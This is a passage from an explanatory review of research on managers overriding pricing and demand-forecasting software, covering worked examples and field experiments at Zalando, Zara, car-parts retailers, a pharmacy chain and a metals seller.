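Now suppose a manager charges $14 for a week. The software predicts 48 sales, but the shop sells 60 units. The line through the two results, 40 sales at $16 and 60 at $14, is the true demand curve, and the software lowers the price to $13.

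Even a bad override can pay for itself this way. If the manager wrongly raises the price to $17, the shop sells 30 units instead of the expected 36 and earns $70 less than it would have at $16. But the software learns the same demand curve, and the shop earns $90 more in each later week. In the last week of the season, the same mistake would cost $70 and leave no later weeks in which to use what the software learned. Real sales vary from week to week, so a shop would need more than one unexpected result to learn the curve, which makes starting early even more valuable.

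CRA also reports that people and software together can outperform either alone, but only if human judgement is distinct enough to improve learning and not so biased that it undermines the algorithm. The summary gives neither the model's assumptions about demand nor the size of the gains, so a retailer can't use it to decide how many overrides to allow. The direction of the result makes sense, since a manager who approves $16 every week adds no information.

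An override can also distort the software's estimate of how price affects sales when the manager acts on information missing from the software's data. Suppose a manager raises the price to $15 for a local festival, when demand is 240 − 10*p*, and sells 90 units. In an ordinary week the shop sells 70 at $13. If the data doesn't include the festival, the software might estimate that higher prices increase sales. The override was sensible, but the retailer needs to record the reason for it or exclude that week from the data.

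Overrides that have little to do with current demand are easier to learn from. *Demand Estimation Using Managerial Responses to Automated Price Recommendations* estimates how sensitive hotel guests are to price by using the delay before managers act on recommended prices. These delays create price differences that don't simply follow demand, though the estimates still require statistical corrections. A second method based on the same delays supported the estimates, but it was less precise and gave consistent results only when the researchers pooled data across hotels.

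Theorists measure the cost of learning as regret, the total profit lost compared with charging the best price from the start. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) compares how quickly regret grows under different assumptions. In some models it grows with the square root of the number of pricing periods, and in others with the logarithm. If all the constants are one, regret after 10,000 periods is about 100 units in the first case and about nine in the second. Stronger assumptions about demand speed up learning only when the profitable prices are also informative. The software stuck at $16 does not meet this condition, because charging the price it estimates to be most profitable provides no new information about demand.

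### Learning behind an approval gate

Miroshnichenko (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Contextual Bandits for Short-Term Rental Dynamic Pricing*, studies pricing software for holiday and other short lets, not retail. A person must accept or change each price before the software can charge it. The software is a contextual bandit, a program that repeatedly chooses among options using information about the situation and receives the result of only the option it chose. It learns slowly because each night produces one booking or none.

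The method records both the recommended price and the price the person charged, and learns from the latter. Retailers could benefit from doing the same. If the software recommends $16 but a manager charges $14, recording those sales under $16 would corrupt the data.

Miroshnichenko argues that records from an older pricing system can give a new one a head start without the usual statistical correction, if the same person approved prices in the same way throughout. In the tests, the head start cut the start-up period from about 150 episodes to about 30. The data covered 1,461 nights at one two-room property, and the rewards came from a demand model fitted to the same history, which the paper acknowledges is circular. In a separate simulation based partly on listings in Vail, the head start reduced total regret over 200 episodes by only 6.4 per cent.

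The theorem behind the method states that the prices charged under the old and new systems follow the same distribution if the approval rule stays the same, but the paper's appendix acknowledges that this equality "need not hold in general". For example, if a manager accepts 80 per cent of recommendations, and the old system recommended $100 where the new one recommends $120, most charged prices will differ. The paper also interprets a test result of *p* = 0.000 as a strong match, although such a low value indicates a difference. Old records may still provide useful starting estimates, but human approval alone doesn't make them equivalent to new ones.

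### Customers' losses and managers who change

All these pricing models measure the seller's revenue or profit, but customers can gain from a cap that costs the seller money. Economists measure that gain as a rise in consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay and what they paid. In the spike example, the $15 cap raises consumer surplus from $20 to $125 if the spike is false, and from $720 to $1,125 if it is real. Customers therefore gain $405 in a real spike, while the seller loses $90. The 30 per cent threshold is a rule for maximising profit, and a retailer that gave consumer surplus the same weight as profit would impose the cap whatever the chance of a false spike.

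The result also depends on stock. If the shop has only 120 units during a real spike and sells them to willing buyers at random, customers gain $180 from the cap and the seller loses $360. Price floors raise the opposite concern because they can increase profit by making customers pay more.

Chen and colleagues leave fairness to future work. Their price-matching rule lowers the price for shoppers, and the laboratory results in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* suggest that human control can reduce, or sometimes reverse, the upward effect of algorithms on market prices. But customers remember prices, and the *Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* cites work showing that if they judge a price against past ones, a fixed policy that ignores this keeps losing money at a steady rate. A one-week calculation can't include the later losses from teaching customers that $18 is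 normal.

The models also assume the human rule stays the same, but a cap can become wrong when conditions change. If the unit cost of the $13 product rose from $6 to $12, its best price would be $16, and a $15 cap that once caught false spikes would cut profit every week. People also don't apply one rule to every product. Huelden and colleagues found that Zalando's category managers choose which products to override.

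Experience won't necessarily improve the rule either. Chen and colleagues describe a model by de Véricourt and Gurkan in which a person who can override an algorithm but never deliberately tests it may never learn which of them is better.

The software's recommendations may also depend on how people respond to them. *On the strategic interaction of AI advisors and human managers*, a summary of research on hotel pricing, describes managers for whom changing a price takes effort. Suppose a manager ignores any recommended change of less than $2, the current price is $13 and the best price is now $14.50. Software designed to maximise revenue does better by recommending $15, because the manager would ignore a recommendation of $14.50. The hotel then charges 50 cents too much, and anyone who modelled the recommendation as the software's estimate of the best price would misjudge both the software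 and the manager. The researchers estimate that fully automating pricing would increase hotel revenue, even though the hotels would lose their managers' knowledge of the rooms.

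## Field experiments on overriding algorithmic prices

Huelden and colleagues ran two experiments to test whether Zalando's category managers make money by overriding the software. A "listing" is one product in one country, so a boot sold in three countries counts as three listings.

### Blocking the overrides that looked worst

To limit the commercial risk, the researchers first ran a pilot on overrides that seemed unlikely to increase profit. They ranked the managers' price changes by a score that compares the software's predicted profit margin at the manager's price with its predicted margin at its own price. The pilot used only the lower-scoring half, which covered 32,897 products and 124,923 listings in 12 countries.

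Huelden and colleagues sorted similar listings into 5,593 clusters and randomised whole clusters instead of single listings. If one pair of black ankle boots kept its discount and a similar pair lost it, shoppers might switch to the discounted pair, and the comparison would exaggerate the effect of the discount. In the control group, the category managers' discounts took effect as usual, while in the treatment group the software's price stayed in place. The experiment lasted 15 days, and the managers didn't know about it.

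Blocking the overrides raised prices by 30 per cent. Unit sales fell by 65 per cent and revenue by 60 per cent, but profit rose by 237 per cent. (The paper measures prices in logarithms, and its estimate of 0.305 converts to nearly 36 per cent.)

The profit figure is so large because the discounted products had been earning almost nothing. Suppose boots cost the retailer €50 a pair, and 100 pairs sell at a manager's discounted price of €50.80, for a profit of €80. Without the discount, 35 pairs sell at €58. Revenue falls by 60 per cent, from €5,080 to €2,030, but profit rises by €200 to €280, an increase of 250 per cent. The same €200 would be a 10 per cent gain on a product that had been earning €2,000 in profit. The 14 per cent price rise in this example matches the increase in revenue per unit implied by the pilot's sales and revenue figures. The 30 per cent average is higher and also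 counts listings that sold nothing.

The discounted products may have been making a loss overall. Huelden and colleagues divide the change in profit by the size of the original profit, ignoring its sign, so a rise from €100 to €337 and a swing from a €100 loss to a €137 profit would both appear as 237 per cent. They say that, without blocking, one half of the pilot's listings would have made a profit and the other half a loss, but they don't say which half was which or give amounts in euros.

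### Blocking every override

The second experiment ran for 13 days and covered Zalando's whole range, about 650,000 products and five million listings in eight countries. This time the researchers blocked every human change in the treatment group, whatever its score. Managers had proposed and approved changes for about 7 per cent of listings.

| Effect of blocking overrides | Price | Units sold | Revenue | Profit | 95% interval for profit |
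|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot: lower-scoring overrides | +30% | −65% | −60% | +237% | +178% to +295% |
| Whole range: all listings | −0.3% | −6% | −4% | −4% | −9% to +2% |
| Whole range: listings with an override | +14% | −39% | −38% | −13% | −29% to +4% |
| Of these, better-scoring half | +14% | −50% | −51% | −32% | −54% to −11% |
| Of these, worse-scoring half | +14% | −27% | −21% | +10% | −9% to +30% |

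On the listings that managers had changed, blocking their overrides cut revenue by 38 per cent and had no statistically significant effect on profit. The confidence interval includes a substantial loss of profit, so the experiment is no reason for Zalando to ban overrides. Listings where overrides were blocked had already been earning about 22 per cent less than the others before the experiment began. A simpler analysis that ignored earlier sales put the fall in profit at 30 per cent, which was barely statistically significant, but the smaller estimate is more credible because it accounts for this difference.

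The average combines good and bad overrides. Blocking the better-scoring half reduced profit by about a third, so those discounts had been raising profit. Blocking the worse-scoring half may have raised profit slightly, but the estimate is too imprecise to tell.

For the lower-scoring half of overrides, the profit gain was 237 per cent in the pilot but 10 per cent in the larger experiment. Huelden and colleagues suggest that the larger experiment lacked the statistical power to detect a gain in this group. Low power can't explain the whole gap, since even the top of that experiment's interval is only 30 per cent. The managers' discounts were much deeper in the pilot, and its near-zero starting profit inflated the percentage. A retailer shouldn't expect a gain anywhere near 237 per cent from screening its own overrides.

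Blocking overrides raised prices on the affected listings, but prices across the whole range fell slightly. The researchers believe the software discounted other products a little more to keep the overall price level in balance. The experiment therefore measured the combined effect of removing overrides and the software's response. This is the effect that matters in practice to Zalando, but it might differ at a retailer whose software doesn't target an overall price level.

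### What the score can and can't recognise

Some overrides probably lose money partly because managers have to apply the same discount in every country. Suppose a jacket costs the company €40 and the software sets the price at €80 in both Italy and Sweden. Demand in Sweden is 240 − 2*p*, so the best price there is €80. In Italy the style is going out of fashion and demand has dropped to 200 − 2*p*, so the best price there is €70. A manager who notices this and cuts the price to €70 everywhere raises profit in Italy from €1,600 to €1,800 but lowers it in Sweden from €3,200 to €3,000. The company gains nothing, even though the manager was right about Italy. If it also sold the jacket in a third country with the same demand as Sweden, the price cut would lose it €200.

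In both experiments, blocking overrides made discounts on the same product vary more between countries. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because Zalando didn't test what the same managers would do if they could set a different discount in each country.

In the larger experiment, blocking overrides raised prices by about 14 per cent in both halves but reduced profit only in the better-scoring half, so the score doesn't simply favour smaller discounts. Zalando already used the score to judge pricing efficiency, so applying it to overrides would need little extra engineering.

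The weakness of this score is that it depends on the same forecast that a manager may be trying to correct. If the software hasn't detected the change in Italy, it still forecasts demand there of 240 − 2*p*, predicts that the cut to €70 will lose €200, and gives a good override a bad score. The paper gives no formula for the score. But if it compares predicted profits, an override could score higher than the software's price only where something, such as the guardrail on weekly price changes, had prevented the software from choosing the price with the highest predicted profit.

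Huelden and colleagues explain the profitable overrides similarly. The best results come when a manager wants to go beyond a guardrail and the forecast supports doing so. The score is therefore good at identifying cases where a guardrail was too tight, but less likely to identify cases where a manager knows something that the forecast doesn't reflect. Such knowledge is the usual argument for having a human in the loop. A retailer that blocks low-scoring overrides could let a random few through to find out how often the manager was right.

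### What two weeks of profit leave out

Blocking a discount leaves more stock in the warehouse. In the boots example, it raised profit by €200 but left 65 extra pairs unsold. If those pairs later sell for an average of less than about €46.90, only 6 per cent below cost, the loss on them will exceed that gain. Fashion loses value quickly at the end of a season, so this could easily happen. Huelden and colleagues measured profit day by day and describe no adjustment for the value of remaining stock, although managers often intervene because a product is overstocked.

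Zalando has a longer-term goal, and Gouttes defines the best discount as the one that maximises profit over the year. But the company's test on slow-selling articles showed that accounting for leftover stock doesn't always favour the deeper discount.

Experiments of 13 or 15 days are also too short to show how overrides affect the software's learning, which CRA considers central to the value of overrides. Managers' deep discounts produce sales data at prices the guardrails would otherwise rule out. If Zalando blocked these discounts permanently, its forecasts at those prices might get worse, but the harm would appear only months later.

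Because Zalando's managers could only lower prices, blocking an override always left shoppers with the higher of two prices. Neither experiment measured customer welfare, but blocking overrides fairly clearly left people who wanted the affected products worse off. In the pilot, Zalando earned more while those customers paid more or went without. The better-scoring overrides benefited both the company and its customers, since they lowered prices and raised profit. The experiments can't show whether managers would also be good at spotting prices that are too low.

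### Pharmacy managers who raised prices

*Examining Behavioral Biases in Discretionary Pricing* (2024) reports a field experiment in which a large Chinese pharmacy chain let store managers adjust the prices of certain items. The managers began using this authority after two months and tended to raise prices, mainly on drugs that were already expensive. Sales and revenue fell significantly. The losses were most pronounced among less experienced managers and in stores with little competition, perhaps because managers in those stores felt safest raising prices.

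The managers received a share of their store's revenue, so they probably weren't sacrificing it on purpose. In Gies College of Business' *Discretionary pricing can lead to reduced revenue* (2024), Iris Wang, one of the researchers, explains that a manager can immediately see how a higher price changes the margin but not how many customers it will drive away. Psychologists call this salience bias, the tendency to give too much weight to whatever is easiest to notice.

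The researchers tested the explanation in laboratory experiments in which participants set prices. Some were shown the relationship between price and demand, while others had to click to view it. Both groups tended to raise prices, but those who had to click raised them more. Repeated decisions with immediate feedback reduced the bias, which is consistent with experienced managers doing better in the shops. Wang suggests labelling products whose customers are especially sensitive to price.

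As the $13 product showed, lower revenue doesn't necessarily mean lower profit. The pharmacy managers did badly by the measure that determined their pay, but the chain's profit may have fallen by less than its revenue, or risen. Gies also doesn't describe the chain's original prices as algorithmic, so the study is better evidence about managers' discretion than about overriding software.

Wang says that letting managers change prices without constraints almost always leads to worse outcomes in practice. Zalando's results don't contradict this, because its managers could move prices in only one direction. But the two companies' results suggest that managers don't all share the same pricing bias. Pharmacy managers whose pay depended on revenue set prices too high, while many of the discounts Zalando's managers chose were too deep.

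### Metals salespeople and models of themselves

A US metals seller tried the reverse arrangement, in which people set the price and software suggests a correction. The company sells aluminium and steel to industrial firms. It has no price list, and its salespeople price each order. In *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions*, Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer built a separate statistical model of each of the 17 salespeople from their past decisions, using information such as metal cost, order weight and the client's buying history.

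The models were trained to predict only the prices each salesperson had quoted, not whether the client accepted. They therefore copied any lasting mistakes but removed day-to-day inconsistency. For instance, salespeople tended to accept lower margins after a day when clients had accepted many of their quotes, and the models did not reproduce this pattern.

The experiment lasted eight business days and covered 2,075 quotes containing 4,142 priced items. Each salesperson first entered a price. An email then showed the model's price for a randomly chosen 58 per cent of quotes, and the salesperson could accept it, edit the price or ignore it. For the other quotes, the email asked the salesperson to confirm or edit the price but gave no recommendation, so both groups had a prompt to reconsider.

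Average profit per item was $105.11 with a recommendation and $94.16 without one, a difference of nearly 12 per cent. If the recommendations had no effect, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about three times in 100.

How the recommendations produced this gain is less clear. Clients accepted 50 per cent of the items with a recommendation and 43 per cent of those without, while profit on accepted items hardly differed. Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer conclude that the recommendations worked by bringing prices closer to the model's. But salespeople moved their price towards the model's on only 19 per cent of items when they could see it, compared with 14 per cent when they couldn't. Among items whose price the salesperson left unchanged, acceptance was also about 6.5 percentage points higher with a recommendation, even though the recommendation hadn't affected the price. Salespeople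 chose which prices to leave unchanged, so these items aren't strictly comparable between the two groups, but the pattern suggests that some of the gain was due to chance.

The researchers simulated the effects of greater automation rather than testing them in the experiment. They estimated how clients respond to price and applied the result to 11,621 other quotes. Letting the models set every price raised expected profit by 4.9 per cent over the salespeople's own pricing. A mixed system, in which another program sent 68 per cent of quotes to the models and the rest to salespeople, raised it by 7.8 per cent. The program tended to send salespeople the unusual orders, such as very large or very small ones and those with many items.

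Like Zalando's score, this program uses predictions to decide whose price to use, but it chooses before anyone has priced the order. A salesperson who learns by phone that a client urgently needs metal by Friday can therefore use that knowledge only if the program has assigned them the quote. The simulated gains also depend on accurate estimates of how clients respond.

### Why Zara's managers ignored the software

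The evidence from Zara, the Spanish fashion chain, is observational because managers chose when to follow the software, and nobody randomly blocked or imposed their decisions. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023) studied 374,366 decisions on clearance prices for women's clothing during seven end-of-season sales between 2010 and 2013, as the number of countries grew from 56 to 84.

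In Zara's winter 2010 sale, managers followed the software's recommendations only 61.0 per cent of the time in countries where Zara owned the shops, and 46.4 per cent in franchise countries. They did so even though a 2008 pilot in two countries had raised clearance revenue by 5.8 per cent, and their bonuses depended on revenue, which the software maximised. When managers departed from the recommendations, they usually charged less. The median recommendation was to leave a price unchanged that week, while the managers' median choice was a cut of about 20 per cent.

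Before they had the software, managers cut prices when stock looked likely to outlast the sale, and many seem to have kept doing so. For each extra week that a group of products would take to sell out, managers were about one percentage point more likely to reject the software's recommendation. Selling everything doesn't always maximise revenue, because a higher price on most of the stock can earn more than clearing all of it. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca suggest that full shelves were more visible to managers than a revenue forecast, but they acknowledge that they can't prove a psychological cause from their data.

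When managers in countries with Zara-owned shops had more prices to set, they rejected more of the software's recommendations and tended to merge price groups, which left them with fewer decisions. When franchise managers had more prices to set, they became slightly more likely to accept the recommendations.

In summer 2011, Zara changed the screen to show managers how much revenue they had earned relative to the original value of their stock, which had no clear effect. A year later, it added each manager's figure from the same week of the previous year, and franchise managers' adherence rose by about 9.5 percentage points compared with managers in the other countries. Managers may have found the figure more useful once they had something to compare it with.

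This comparison is weaker than a randomised test because Zara changed every manager's screen at the same time, and the managers in the comparison group had helped to design the changes. Adherence rose by 15 points among the franchise managers who had followed the software least, and fell by nearly five among those who had followed it most. Some of this would have happened without the new screens, because managers whose adherence is unusually high or low in one period tend to be closer to average in the next.

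Higher adherence to the software's recommendations isn't a benefit in itself. Revenue relative to stock value was generally higher in 2013 than in 2010, but many other things could have changed in those three years. The 2008 pilot makes it likely that following the software helped on average, but it doesn't show which of the rejected recommendations were bad. To find that out, Zara would have needed to block some of its managers' changes at random, as Zalando did.

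## Field evidence on adjusting demand forecasts and stock decisions

When managers override a price, as they did at Zalando and Zara, the demand forecast behind it stays the same. Retail staff can also change the forecast, or overrule the stock decision that software derives from it. In two field experiments in car-parts retailing, profit fell by 5.77 per cent when merchants could overrule the software's stock decisions and rose by 4.92 per cent when they could change its forecasts.

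That looks like a strong argument for input adjustment over overrides, but the experiments differed in other ways too.

### Two experiments with car-parts merchants

Car parts are hard to stock. Each model has around 30,000 of them, most of which fit no other model, and a driver whose car won't start doesn't wait for a back order. Stores sell through their stock only about once a year, so the software has few sales to learn from.

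Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, studied a retailer whose software flagged underperforming parts for removal from particular stores. The software based its forecasts on product histories, local car registrations, the weather and other data. Merchants could veto these removals and rejected more than half of them. According to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021), the retailer followed the vetoes in some stores and ignored them in others chosen at random. The trial ran for 12 months and covered more than 30,000 products. Stores that followed the vetoes made 5.77 per cent less profit.

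Vetoes raised profit by more than 23 per cent on products that were new to the market. The losses came from mature and declining products, which made up most of the range. The researchers think merchants had information about new parts that wasn't available to the software. While a car is under warranty, dealerships repair it with parts bought directly from manufacturers, so manufacturers see early demand before independent retailers have any sales data. The researchers learned in interviews that merchants often get this information by talking to suppliers.

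In the later experiment, reported in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (2025), Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele let merchants at a spare-parts chain change the demand forecasts that an inventory algorithm used. In the comparison group, the algorithm ran without human changes. The web appendix lists 24 merchants and 17,476 products. For the average product, the stock changes involved about 26 stores, with five additions and 21 removals. In the appendix, the researchers check the balance between the two groups by comparing products, which suggests that they randomised products rather than stores.

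The 10 per cent of products with the highest gross margins accounted for about two thirds of the net benefit from merchants' adjustments, and the top 30 per cent accounted for 107 per cent. The second figure exceeds 100 because the software did slightly better alone on some low-margin products. If the chain had let merchants adjust only the top 30 per cent, it would have made a little more money and they would have had far fewer products to review. However, Kesavan and colleagues identified these groups from the experiment's results, so a retailer should test such a rule on new data before relying on it.

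### Does the point of intervention explain the difference?

Changing a forecast should give better results than vetoing a decision to remove a product, because the algorithm still weighs the costs and benefits after the forecast is changed. A veto keeps the product on the shelf however little it is likely to sell.

Suppose a shelf space has to earn $30 a year and a part has a margin of $20. The software keeps the part only where it forecasts at least 1.5 sales a year. It forecasts 0.5, 1.0 and 1.4 sales in three stores, so it recommends removing the part from all of them. A supplier correctly tells a merchant that demand will be 15 per cent higher.

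| Store | Software's forecast | Corrected forecast | Yearly result if the part stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.575 | −$18.50 |
| B | 1.0 | 1.15 | −$7.00 |
| C | 1.4 | 1.61 | +$2.20 |

If the merchant corrects the forecast, the algorithm keeps the part in store C and the retailer gains $2.20. If the merchant vetoes all three removals, the retailer loses $23.30, even though the merchant's information is right. A merchant could veto only the removal from store C, but would have to do this calculation for thousands of combinations of product and store.

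The two experiments can't show how much of the difference this explains, because neither compared vetoes with forecast changes on the same products. They also covered different periods and product ranges, and the software may have differed. Merchants in the veto experiment could only keep products the tool had marked for removal, while a forecast can be raised or lowered. But about four fifths of the store changes in the forecast experiment were also removals, which makes the two tasks more alike.

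A different mix of old and new products is unlikely to account for the gap, even though vetoes helped new products. New products made up only 3 per cent of the forecast experiment and earned roughly average margins. If they also brought in 3 per cent of profit in the veto experiment, vetoes must have reduced profit on everything else by about 6.7 per cent. With those effects, new products would have to bring in about 39 per cent of profit for the overall result to reach a gain of 4.92 per cent. The forecast changes also raised profit on established products with high margins, whereas vetoes lowered it on mature products as a whole.

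The point of intervention therefore remains a plausible but unproven cause. A direct test would randomly assign products from one set to full automation, vetoes or forecast changes. After the veto experiment, the researchers suggested instead letting merchants choose the products and the algorithm decide which stores should carry them. This would use what merchants hear from suppliers without asking merchants to judge each store.

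An observational study of another set of car-parts decisions also found many unhelpful overrides. In FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics' performance*, Choi, Forker, Grabner and Sedatole report that managers overrode 48 per cent of a model's stocking recommendations in one product category. Nearly four in five of those overrides, or 38 per cent of all decisions, were probably mistakes. In another 10 per cent of decisions, managers left a recommendation alone when they might have improved it. Their judgement was more valuable for new products and those with volatile demand.

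Some of the bad overrides reflected pressure from store owners rather than poor forecasting. Managers reduced the recommended stock in 7 per cent of their overrides for company-owned stores and 37 per cent for independent stores. The reductions for independent stores matched the wishes of the owners, who according to the managers were more careful with cash and saw the model as a sales ploy. These cuts often removed products that would probably have sold, so managers who know more than the model can still make worse decisions to please someone else.

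### Measuring whether an adjustment helped

Companies usually judge changes to a forecast by forecast value added, the error before the adjustment minus the error after it. A positive result means that the adjustment brought the forecast closer to actual demand. Here are four products for which the software forecast sales of 100 units:

| Product | Adjusted forecast | Actual demand | Error before | Error after | Forecast value added |
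|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soup | 60 | 50 | 50 | 10 | +40 |
| Sun cream | 150 | 120 | 20 | 30 | −10 |
| Ice cream | 130 | 105 | 5 | 25 | −20 |
| Bread | 105 | 100 | 0 | 5 | −5 |

The average is +1.25 units, so the planner improved accuracy slightly overall, even though three of the four forecasts got worse. A company that looked only at the average might keep every adjustment, even though all the benefit came from the soup correction. The planner was right that sun cream would sell better than the software expected, but raised the forecast too much.

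*Phorecaster365* (2026), which describes a forecasting system for medicines, recommends keeping the forecast from every stage so that companies can make this comparison for the same products and dates. It also warns against ranking reviewers by their results, because some may receive harder cases. For example, a reviewer who handles promotions might cut the average error from 50 units to 35, while a colleague who handles bread cuts it from 5 to 4. The promotions reviewer removed more error but has more left, and the bread reviewer had little to remove.

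Kesavan and colleagues go a step further and separate the useful part of merchants' changes from the noise they add. They write the software's error as ε and the merchant's change as η. Apart from any consistent bias, the spread of errors after the change is:

var(ε + η) = var(ε) + var(η) + 2cov(ε, η)

The middle term is the variation the changes add. The covariance is negative if merchants tend to cut forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low. The changes help only if this effect outweighs the added variation. Suppose the software's forecasts are always 10 units off, too high half the time and too low the other half. A merchant who changes every forecast by 6 units has to choose the right direction more than 65 per cent of the time to reduce the average squared error. With changes of 12 units, the merchant has to be right more than 80 per cent of the time.

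In the forecast experiment, the merchants' changes added about 2,361 to the variance, but their tendency to offset the software's errors removed about 4,130. Correcting a steady bias contributed almost nothing, so the improvement must have come from merchants' knowledge of particular products rather than from noticing that the software always forecast too low.

However, more accurate forecasts don't always increase profit. Forecast changes raised profit more for products from large suppliers than for those from small ones, but the gain in accuracy wasn't statistically significant in either group.

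When shortages cost a shop much more than leftovers, it can earn more with a less accurate forecast. Suppose a part earns a $20 margin, each leftover unit costs $5, and demand is ten units three times out of four and 14 the rest of the time. A forecast of ten has an average error of one unit, and a forecast of 14 has an average error of three. If the shop orders whatever it forecasts, it earns an average of $200 with the first and $205 with the second. By the forecast value added measure, the change from ten to 14 would be a mistake. It would be better to keep the forecast at ten and have the ordering system add four units of safety stock, since other parts of the business may use the same forecast.

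### More human involvement made some forecasts much worse

Revilla, Saenz and colleagues (2023), in *Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction*, tested how much people should be involved in forecasting. They studied a multinational consumer goods supplier that was forecasting demand from one of China's largest online retailers. They randomly assigned each of 1,888 products to one of three arrangements for 50 weeks.

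The forecasting process had six steps, including estimating how demand would divide among distribution centres and deciding how to weight the supplier's forecast against the retailer's. Under automation, people intervened in none of them. Under adjustable automation, they could intervene in those two, and under augmentation they worked with the software on all six. Fifteen forecasters took part, each with more than four years' experience. The researchers capped the number of products under augmentation because it meant extra work for the forecasters, and only 269 received it.

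The researchers treated products launched within the previous six months as highly uncertain and older products as less uncertain. Lower figures in the table mean smaller errors, and 0.50 in the two-week rows means an error of 50 per cent of actual demand.

| Product and forecast horizon | Automation | Adjustable automation | Augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| New, 2 weeks | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.99 |
| New, 13 weeks | 1.05 | 0.92 | 2.23 |
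| Established, 2 weeks | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| Established, 13 weeks | 1.59 | 1.35 | 0.78 |

For new products, augmentation more than doubled the error at both horizons, while adjustable automation made no statistically significant difference. For established products, augmentation halved the error of the 13-week forecast but didn't improve the two-week forecast. Adjustable automation had the lowest two-week error, about 39 per cent below automation's.

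Revilla and colleagues attribute the pattern to how people handle noisy data. Over a long horizon, experienced forecasters can use their knowledge of a product's usual life cycle. In the short term, or with little history, they are more likely to mistake random movement for a trend.

The paper's definition of the 13-week measure is ambiguous, and part of it describes a ratio of forecast to actual demand. If the measure is that ratio, a perfect score would be 1, not 0. Augmentation would still come closest for established products and be furthest off for new ones, so the main contrast holds either way.

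More seriously, the results come only from week 50, in April 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, when sales histories were an unusually poor guide to demand. If new products made up the same share of every group, only about 70 new products received augmentation. The experiment also doesn't show which of the six steps caused the large errors, or whether the better forecasts increased profit.

The results for new products are the opposite of those in car parts. One possible reason is that the online retailer sent its own demand indicators for the next 13 weeks to the forecasting system, so the software already had some of the information people might have added. The car-parts merchants could learn from suppliers about sales that were missing from the retailer's data. Whether a new product is a good candidate for human adjustment therefore depends partly on whether anyone has information about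 it that the software lacks.

### Why increases go wrong more often than cuts

Observational records cover far more forecasts than these experiments do. In *Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting*, Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl (2022) examined 30 million forecasts for a large European grocer in 2019, each for one product in one store on one day. Planners commonly made large increases to the forecasts, but these were often inaccurate. Large cuts were rarer and generally more accurate. On average, the planners' adjustments didn't improve accuracy.

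Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, found a similar pattern when they pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six earlier studies. Adjustments typically improved the forecasts for just over half of the products, while a tiny change in a random direction would improve a forecast about half the time. Results varied between the datasets. Increases were more likely than cuts to make a forecast worse, and large cuts were particularly likely to help.

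The problem with increases seems to be their size. *Light-touch forecasting* (2025) examined more than 3.5 million decisions in two case studies and found that planners were good at choosing the direction of a change and the size of a cut, but bad at choosing the size of an increase. An increase in the right direction still makes the forecast worse if it is more than twice as large as it should be. For example, if a sun cream forecast is 20 units too low and the planner adds 50, the new forecast is 30 units too high.

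Part of the explanation is that a planner can cut a forecast of 100 units by at most 100 but can raise it by any amount. The reasons for cuts and increases probably differ too. A planner who makes a large cut may know that the shop has cancelled a promotion or is about to drop the product. Increases can reflect the sales team's hopes, and Fildes and Goodwin (2024), in *Judgmental adjustments of computer-based forecasts*, mention optimism as one cause of adjustments. Another is a large error in the previous forecast, which may have been chance. Planners may also raise a forecast because they fear empty shelves more than leftover stock. As the example with the $5 leftovers showed, this can be sensible even when it makes the forecast less accurate.

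Sales data can also make cuts look better than they are. Suppose the software forecasts 100 units, a planner cuts this to 60 and the shop orders 60. If 100 customers want the product, the shop sells 60 and turns 40 away. If the retailer treats sales as demand, the adjusted forecast looks perfect and its forecast value added is +40. An unnecessary increase, by contrast, would leave visible unsold stock. Before concluding that its planners are good at cutting forecasts, a retailer should exclude days when products sold out or estimate the missing demand.

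Fildes and colleagues found only weak evidence that forecasters made good use of information the algorithm lacked. The forecasters seemed to respond instead to irrelevant or less informative cues. This is compatible with the car-parts result, because merchants who talk to suppliers may know more than the average planner, and even in the car-parts case most of the benefit came from a minority of products.

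### Using judgement without accepting it whole

If planners adjust forecasts in the right direction but by the wrong amount, a company can correct the amount. Fildes and colleagues found that debiasing, which corrects adjusted forecasts for people's consistent errors, improved accuracy. In a simple version, the company checks how much of past increases was justified. If planners usually raise forecasts by twice as much as they should, the system applies half of each new increase and leaves decreases unchanged.

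For the four products above, this rule raises the average forecast value added from 1.25 to about 11.9 units. The sun cream forecast becomes 125 instead of 150, which turns a harmful change into a useful one. Halving the increases for bread and ice cream only reduces the damage, because those products needed little or no increase. The correction also has to be kept up to date, because planners who know the system halves their increases may start doubling them.

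*Light-touch forecasting* bases its method on the same difference between increases and cuts. The method needs less input from planners than traditional methods and performs about as well. In an online experiment, it reduced planning time by 38 per cent. For a retailer with thousands of products, the time saved may matter more than a small gain in accuracy.

Another option is to give human judgement to the forecasting model as data. Baecke, De Baets and Vanderheyden (2017), in *Investigating the added value of integrating human judgement into statistical demand forecasting*, compared two ways of doing this at an international publisher. One used the experts' predictions to restrict what the model could forecast. The other used them as a predictive variable, so the model could learn from past results how much weight to give them. Treating them as a variable improved accuracy in every scenario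 and produced higher estimated profit than using them as restrictions. But where the restrictions worked well, it lost some of their benefit, because the model learns an average weight and so discounts experts even when they are exactly right.

Brau, Aloysius and Siemsen (2023), in *Demand Planning for the Digital Supply Chain*, tested two methods that ask planners for narrower information. In integrative judgement learning, the planner estimates the size of an event's effect, and the algorithm uses that estimate to produce the forecast. In human-guided learning, the planner only reports that an event is coming, and the algorithm estimates its effect.

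Suppose a shop normally sells 100 bags of crisps in a weekend and a planner knows that a football final is coming. With ordinary adjustment, the planner might raise the forecast to 160, and the shop would order that amount. With integrative judgement learning, the planner estimates an extra 60 bags, but the algorithm has learned that similar estimates were about double the real increase, so it forecasts 130. With human-guided learning, the planner only marks the weekend, and the algorithm forecasts 135 if earlier finals raised sales by 35 per cent.

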